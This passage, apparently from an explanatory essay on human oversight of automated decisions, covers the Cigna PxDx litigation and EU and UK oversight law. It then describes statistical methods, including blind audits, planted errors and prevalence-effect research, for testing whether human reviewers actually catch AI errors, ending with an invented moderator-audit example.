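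Medical directors also received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The reporting does not link these scorecards to pay. When Cigna complained that ProPublica had accused it of giving doctors incentives to deny care, ProPublica replied that it had not said that in its article.

Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which summarises both sides' positions, Cigna says that PxDx speeds up the approval of covered services and sends only mismatched claims to doctors. It says the doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information. Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the service was necessary. However, ProPublica reported on an internal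 document that estimated only 5% of people would appeal.

Several patients sued over PxDx. Under their health plans, a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this term because doctors used the system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading. The judge wrote that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors allegedly couldn't oversee the algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on a request.

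At that stage the judge had to treat most of the patients' allegations as true, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs' challenges to PxDx because Cigna showed, with uncontradicted evidence, that the system had not processed their claims. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatment.

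A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026, leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and witnesses were still giving depositions. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the brief asking the court to let the case proceed on behalf of other patients. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027.

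### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human oversight is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

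In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to a credit score produced before the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay loans. A bank made the final decision, but it refused almost everyone with a low score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The court did not say how often a bank must follow the score for its reliance to count as strong. The rate of agreement alone would be a poor test, because even careful reviewers would rarely disagree with a very accurate score.

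Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set more detailed rules for high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use to decide who can receive benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design a system so that the person overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output and interrupt its operation. That person must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

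These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Ordinary content moderation and data labelling are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Moderation comes under the Digital Services Act, which requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and does not let platforms make those decisions by automated means alone.

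The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can decide by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The Act does not specify how much authority or time a reviewer needs.

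None of these rules sets a reviewer's pay or a minimum time per case. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closest to protecting reviewers who refuse a model's output. It covers companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms, that use software to manage workers. People who oversee this software must have the authority to override its decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

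| Rule | Power over the output | Pay or standing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Change the decision | Nothing specific | Enough, by implication, to consider all relevant data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Override an output or interrupt the system | Nothing specific | "Necessary support", with no minimum time |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, with no list of powers | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
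| EU Platform Work Directive | Override a decision | Protection from dismissal and discipline | "Sufficient human resources", with no minimum time |

An organisation could therefore give its reviewers full legal authority and still expect a decision every 30 seconds. A regulator might treat that pace as evidence that the review was only a token one, much as the California judge referred to the alleged 1.2 seconds. But the regulator would first need to obtain the handling times, then argue the point case by case.

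### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that called for such oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies required. They often followed bad advice and overrode good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output did not consistently help.

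Green also argues that such a rule can legitimise a system that should not be in use. A government can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. The official then takes the blame for mistakes, although somebody else chose the algorithm and set the working conditions. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the algorithm was used.

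The reporting on Cigna illustrates his concern, although it involves a company rather than a government. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former official who helped conceive PxDx said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. If the reporting is right, the doctors' signatures helped Cigna treat the denials as lawful but gave patients little protection.

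The lawsuits also suggest a reply to Green. The California judge let the case continue because Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide, and the surviving claims against UnitedHealth depend on a similar written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide. A requirement for human review can therefore help people challenge a review that exists only on paper, although the challenge may take years and most patients with a $350 bill will never sue.

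In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues propose that, for oversight to work, an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Authority to refuse gives a reviewer only the first of these. A reviewer who can refuse a medical recommendation may still lack the patient's file or be too tired to read it.

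This reply is compatible with much of Green's proposal. If oversight works only under certain conditions, an organisation should show that its reviewers have those conditions before it relies on their approval. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do until then. Removing a weak review without replacing it would let through the errors that reviewers still catch, but keeping it may help the organisation put off harder questions about the system. A regulator could reduce both problems by keeping the review but refusing to accept it as evidence of safety until the organisation has measured what share of errors the reviewers catch.

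### Whether authority raises detection

The experiments described so far do not isolate the effect of authority. Beck and colleagues' participants could all reject any suggestion but still missed most of the errors that required understanding the definitions, so being free to reject suggestions was not enough for them to catch these errors. The Gujarat trial made auditors more independent, but it made other changes at the same time.

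Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score calculated by software to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

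The hotline staff had information from the call and from county records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The study is good evidence that people with authority and independent information can resist some of a system's errors. It does not measure how much the authority contributed, because it had no comparison group that saw the same information but could not override the score.

More authority to reject output is likely to help most when reviewers notice many errors but don't report them. Suppose reviewers notice 60% of errors but report only half of those because rejections count against them. They then report 30% of all errors, and removing the penalty could raise that to as much as 60%. If they notice only 10% of errors, because they have 15 seconds per case or don't understand the subject, and again report half, removing the penalty could raise the share reported from 5%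 to 10% at most.

Over time, authority may also affect how hard reviewers look. In the ten-hour example of Lijo's search model, if the organisation acts on only half of the reviewer's rejections, finding an error is worth half as much and the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to about 8.9. If it acts on one in ten, the best time is under a minute. A reviewer might stop checking because managers ignored most earlier rejections, and new formal authority wouldn't change much until managers began to act on what the reviewer found.

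An organisation could test the effect of authority by requiring written reasons for rejections from a random half of its reviewers but not from the other half, while keeping pay, time and cases the same. If the reviewers who did not have to give reasons rejected more outputs, the organisation would still need to check how many of those outputs were wrong, since some of the extra rejections could be false alarms.

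## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Before it runs any test, an organisation can sometimes show that its reviewers miss most errors. Even if every override is right, the detection rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the model's error rate, which is the same bound that an agreement target sets. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and the logs show that reviewers override 1% of its outputs, they catch at most 20% of the errors. If only half of those overrides are right, they catch 10%.

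The bound can reveal that reviewers missed errors, but it can't confirm that they caught them all. When the model error rate and the override rate are both 5%, reviewers may be catching every error or none. The bound also requires an error rate from the same queue and period, because a vendor's figure from a public benchmark may come from much easier cases.

### Fast decisions and identical answers

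Logs can also show decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the file. Someone who reads 300 words a minute needs two minutes to read a 600-word benefits letter, plus time to check any bank statements. If the log shows that a caseworker signed the letter after 15 seconds, the caseworker probably didn't read it all. But some people open a dozen files, read them and then enter all the decisions together, and the log may start timing only at the last click. Some letters also have an error in the first line that is enough to decide the outcome. A slow decision is even weaker evidence of how carefully the caseworker read, since they may have been on the phone.

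Long runs of the same answer are suspicious too. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error and raises no false alarms would still accept 40 outputs in a row about 13% of the time, but would accept a whole batch of 200 less than once in 28,000 batches. These figures hold only if errors are spread evenly, and often they aren't. If a faulty software update put all of a week's errors into Tuesday's files, 200 acceptances on Monday could all be correct. A specialist can check whether a batch was reviewed correctly by redoing a sample from it.

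### Finding out how often the model is wrong

The test starts by estimating the model's error rate. Specialists decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output or the reviewer's decision. Two work separately, and a third settles their disagreements before anyone compares their answers with the model's. A specialist who sees the output first may accept the same plausible mistakes as the reviewer. The estimated error rate would then be too low, which would make the reviewers look better than they are.

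If 20 of 400 sampled outputs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If reviewers override 1% of outputs, the most they could be catching is between 13% and 31% of the errors, which would be a poor result even at the top of that range.

Sometimes an organisation wants to show the reverse, that a model is reliable enough to use without review. If the model's error rate were exactly $q$, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen outputs were all correct would be $(1-q)^k$. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $q$, the organisation needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

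$$(1-q)^k \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 20$ is almost exactly 3 and $-\ln(1-q)$ is close to $q$ when $q$ is small. It takes 59 audited outputs without a failure to show that the error rate is below 5%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. In the ten-hour example from Lijo's search model, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.85%, and it takes 352 outputs without a failure to show that the rate is below that.

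A single failure in the sample raises the requirement to about $4.7/q$. The rule assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor finds only 80%, the requirement for a clean sample rises to about $3.75/q$. In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted 140 financial briefs without a mistake, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. Lijo calls that count generous because the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings, so they were not 140 independent tests. A clean record also applies only to the kind of task tested, and the organisation should start counting again when the vendor changes the model.

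### Planting errors of several kinds

A blind sample of 400 outputs with a 5% error rate contains only about 20 errors, which is too few to measure detection well. Testers can get more by planting errors.

Many countries already require airports to use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was a test image, and one whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

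Testers plant errors in AI output by changing the AI's answer rather than the case. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. The radiologists saw no AI results the first time. The other three times they saw sham results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong (eight false positives and four false negatives). This design helps distinguish overreliance from difficulty, because if a radiologist misses a tumour only when the AI also misses it, the tumour was not too hard for them to see. However, six readers and four false negatives give only 24 decisions per session about findings the AI missed.

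The planted errors need to resemble the model's own. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the wrong figures taken from another company's accounts, but between 44% and 67% of each other kind, such as transposed digits or a figure from an earlier period. The borrowed figure appeared twice in the same brief, which made it easier to spot. The people in Beck and colleagues' study were also much better at catching slips than misunderstood definitions. The best source of planted errors is therefore the list of real errors from the blind review. A tester can recreate each one in a new case and plant enough of every kind to measure the catch rate for each.

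The system has to remove planted errors after the reviewer decides, so that no applicant receives a deliberately wrong letter. Reviewers should know that their employer plants errors, though not where. The tester should also edit some correct outputs without making them wrong, because otherwise odd formatting or a late timestamp could reveal which outputs contain planted errors.

### How many planted errors a test needs

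Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%, and Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 50% to 69%. The team may be catching half of these errors or more than two-thirds.

If those 100 errors are split evenly among four kinds, the interval for each kind is much wider. Catching 15 out of 25 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 41% to 77%. Testing reliably whether one team catches 70% and another 60% takes about 360 planted errors per team. These intervals are accurate only if each decision is independent, so the tester should spread the errors across many reviewers rather than give all 100 to two people, whose individual performance would then largely determine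 the result.

The false alarm rate is calculated from correct outputs that went through both the blind review and the ordinary queue. It is also worth measuring for each type of case, because a reviewer who has learned to distrust every income figure will catch all the wrong ones but reject many right ones.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers may do worse as a model improves because they seldom see an error. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews this research and notes that people also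 decide faster that nothing is there when targets are rare.

Becker and colleagues cite studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners in their own fields. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, because real tumours and hidden weapons are also hard to see.

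*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It estimated separately how well people distinguish targets from non-targets and how much evidence they require before reporting a target. People distinguished rare targets about as well as common ones, but they required more evidence when targets were rare, by about 1.8 standard deviations. That is a very large shift, though the true figure is probably lower because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects.

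Some of this shift is reasonable. Suppose an odd wording appears in 60% of a model's wrong outputs and 5% of its correct ones. If half of the outputs in a queue are wrong, an output with the odd wording is wrong 92% of the time. If 1% are wrong, it is wrong only 11% of the time. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject it in the first queue and accept it in the second. But a missed error often does more harm than a false alarm, and the reviewer's habits may not account for that.

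### Does the effect reach moderators and people who check AI?

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students labelled pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority answer of seven students increased the share missed, because the typical student was wrong more often than right about a cancerous cell.

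These students labelled pictures from scratch, whereas work with detection software is closer to checking AI. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) describe how readers looking for rare cancers in mammograms miss more of them, and raise more false alarms, when computer-aided detection gives a wrong result. An accurate aid reduces the misses that come with rarity, according to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. These findings concern rare cancers rather than rare software mistakes, which research on automation in general addresses more directly. Operators check a system less as its failures become rarer, according to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

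None of these experiments tested content moderators, whose work differs from searching for a gun in a suitcase. A moderator often sees the whole post and has to decide which category it belongs to. In that sort of task, rarity can lead to more false alarms instead of more misses. Caruso and colleagues discuss experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include milder examples. A reviewer who did this would reject more borderline outputs as real errors became scarce. The prevalence effect is therefore a plausible risk for moderators, and a company should test for it in its own queue, measuring false alarms as well as misses.

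### Whether planted errors or rewards help

Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in blocks of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student did a block with no extra displays and a block with 50 added. For about half of the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were mixed in with the others. For the rest, half of the extra displays contained a T, and they came in a single burst halfway through. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts in the block with extra displays, with hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

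The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking provided a possible explanation, since people looked sooner at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often but did not look at more of the display. A team that plants only wrong dates may therefore train its reviewers to look at dates.

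The experiment also added a large proportion of targets. Adding 50 displays with a T to 250 ordinary ones raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If a model has a 5% error rate, planting one error for every five real cases would raise the share of cases with errors to about 21% and add a fifth to the reviewers' workload. Planting two errors per 100 real cases would raise the share only to about 7%, which might be too little to change reviewers' expectations.

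If reviewers see an error in every fifth case during a test, they may catch a larger share of them than they would on a normal day. To measure the normal detection rate, a tester should plant few errors over a longer period. A manager can plant many errors to keep reviewers alert, but should not report the resulting score as the detection rate for ordinary work.

Results outside the laboratory are mixed. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Labellers received feedback on images with known answers, and the researchers varied only how many of these showed cancerous cells. Among the unlabelled images, the share was always one in five. When half of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, rather than a fifth, labellers missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images too, but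 raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve detection over having two people read each image. That is a demanding comparison, since a second reader costs far more than a few test cases.

Epping and colleagues had more success by asking some labellers for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. They used the known-answer images to correct the labellers' tendency to guess too low, then averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average as well. When a fifth of the known-answer images showed cancerous cells, this method cut misses to around 9%, with about 3% false alarms. A company would need several reviewers per case to use it, which is realistic for training data but much less so for benefits letters.

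Rewards can also shift attention towards rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets carried the same reward. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivating people, or misleading them about their results, reduces their tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. But reviewers who find out that their employer invented missed errors will probably stop trusting it. Honest feedback needs care too, because Caruso and colleagues found that the low prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no target.

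### Comparing output with and without review

The detection rate doesn't show whether reviewers fix the errors they catch or make correct outputs wrong, so the last step is to count errors in the work the organisation finally uses. Lijo recommends that auditors check finished work done with and without the tool, without knowing which is which. The same method works for comparing outputs with and without review.

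The simplest test randomly assigns outputs to review or no review and compares the error rates of the two groups. It needs about 1,500 outputs in each group to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3%. An organisation that keeps the model's original outputs can test far fewer cases by having specialists judge both the original and the final version of each. About 500 cases are enough if review corrects 2.3% of all outputs and introduces errors into 0.3%. This test also avoids sending anyone unreviewed letters.

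From this result, the organisation can calculate how much review time it takes to prevent one error. If checking takes four minutes per case and cuts errors from 5% to 3%, reviewers spend 200 minutes for each error they prevent. That is worthwhile if the error is a wrongful refusal that would take a tribunal two days to undo, but not if it is a misplaced comma.

Review can also bring no benefit. In one part of Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 briefs and corrected nothing, because they contained no errors. Drafting with a cheap model and then reviewing produced 20 correct briefs, as did having a stronger model write them alone, but it cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

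### When people make good output worse

When a model makes few errors, reviewers can introduce more errors than they fix. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors and correct 90% of those they catch. They also change 2% of correct outputs, and 40% of these changes introduce a mistake. If the model's error rate is 5%, review reduces it to about 3.1%. If the model's error rate is 1%, the same reviewers raise it to about 1.25%, because they correct errors in 0.54% of outputs and introduce errors in 0.79%.

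A randomised trial at Yale may show this happening. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing a test comparing two web pages. Participants worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models. They earned $15 per task, plus $15 more if an experienced professional graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

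On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. Merali also had graders score answers that the models produced alone. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7, and people using them scored higher. The strongest models scored about 5 to 6, but people using them averaged only about 4.35. The quality of people's work showed no relation to the power of the model they used. Merali concludes that participants lowered the quality of the best models' work towards their own level.

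The trial doesn't show that they did so by editing. Participants had a task and a chatbot, but no finished answer from the model to check. Some may have asked for help with only half of the task, left out documents that the model needed, or stopped once the result looked acceptable. They finished about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models, so they may have taken the benefit of a better model as time saved. A registry entry by Merali for what appears to be the same trial lists sixteen models and five professions, while the paper covers thirteen models and three professions.

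A researcher could test whether reviewers lower the quality by giving them the strong model's complete answer and grading it before and after they work on it. Any organisation that keeps both versions can do this with its own cases. If the reviewers' changes make the answers worse overall, one remedy is to let reviewers mark suspected errors without changing the text, and have someone else decide whether to change it.

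### An audit of twelve moderators

These tests can also show why reviewers miss errors. In an invented example, twelve moderators check posts that software has flagged for breaking a platform's rules. Together they review about 32,000 posts a week, spending 40 seconds on each. When they miss a wrong flag, the platform removes a harmless post. According to the logs, they override 1.5% of flags.

The manager has policy specialists judge 400 flagged posts, mixed with unflagged ones so that the specialists can't tell which ones the software flagged. They find 32 of the flags (8%) wrong. The moderators are therefore catching at most about 19% of wrong flags. Of the 32, three were plain misreadings of a picture, 15 were on posts that were harmless in the context of their thread, six involved regional slang, and eight were on news footage that the rules allow.

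Next the manager plants 1,600 wrong flags over four weeks, using old harmless posts. This raises the share of wrong flags only from 8% to about 9%. Each moderator works for one week under each of four conditions, in random order, and other staff handle any posts left over in slower weeks. In the first, usual condition, nothing changes. The other three remove the time limit, and the second changes nothing else. In the third, moderators also earn a bonus for each wrong flag they catch, less a deduction for each false alarm. In the fourth, they record a private opinion that their supervisors never see, and a specialist makes the actual decision. Each condition contains 100 planted errors of each kind.

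| Wrong flags caught, out of 100 | Usual conditions | No time limit | No limit, with bonus | No limit, private opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread picture | 55 | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| Harmless in context | 10 | 38 | 72 | 41 |
| Regional slang | 12 | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Permitted news footage | 8 | 12 | 15 | 70 |
| *False alarm rate on correct flags* | *0.4%* | *0.6%* | *2.0%* | *0.9%* |

The moderators catch 21% of planted errors under usual conditions, which is more than the 19% ceiling from the logs. This is possible because the manager planted equal numbers of each kind of error, so misread pictures are more common among the planted errors than in the real queue. Weighted to match the mix of the 32 real errors, the detection rate is about 14%.

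Lack of time explains most of the missed misread pictures, since moderators catch 84 once the time limit is removed. More time also helps them catch context errors, but many still don't open the thread until they are offered money, so motivation matters too. With slang, neither time nor money improves results by more than chance could explain. The manager gives the same posts to colleagues who speak the dialect, and they catch 81, so the moderators lack the skill. If those colleagues had caught only 20, it would be more likely that the screen didn't show enough to judge the posts.

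The problem with the news footage is authority. In private, moderators recognise 70 of the 100 wrong flags, but they override only 12 when their decisions count. Several say this is because a supervisor queries every violent video they leave up. They reject only slightly more correct flags in private, so they are not simply saying that everything should stay up.

For posts that need context, the bonus would save about 440 more harmless posts a week than lifting the time limit alone, but it would also leave up about 410 more that break the rules. The manager instead has the software display the thread beside the post, which removes most of the effort the bonus would have paid for. Moderators who speak the dialect get the slang posts, and supervisors stop querying news footage unless a specialist disagrees with the decision.

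In another round of planted errors, the moderators catch 73%, weighted by the real mix of errors, with a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The average review now takes 65 seconds, so the same queue needs 20 moderators instead of 12. The manager expects the number of harmless posts removed each week to fall from about 2,200 to about 700, and checks this with a new blind audit of 400 flagged posts. The audit should find about nine wrong flags that the moderators missed. If it finds 20, the planted errors were probably easier to spot than the real ones.
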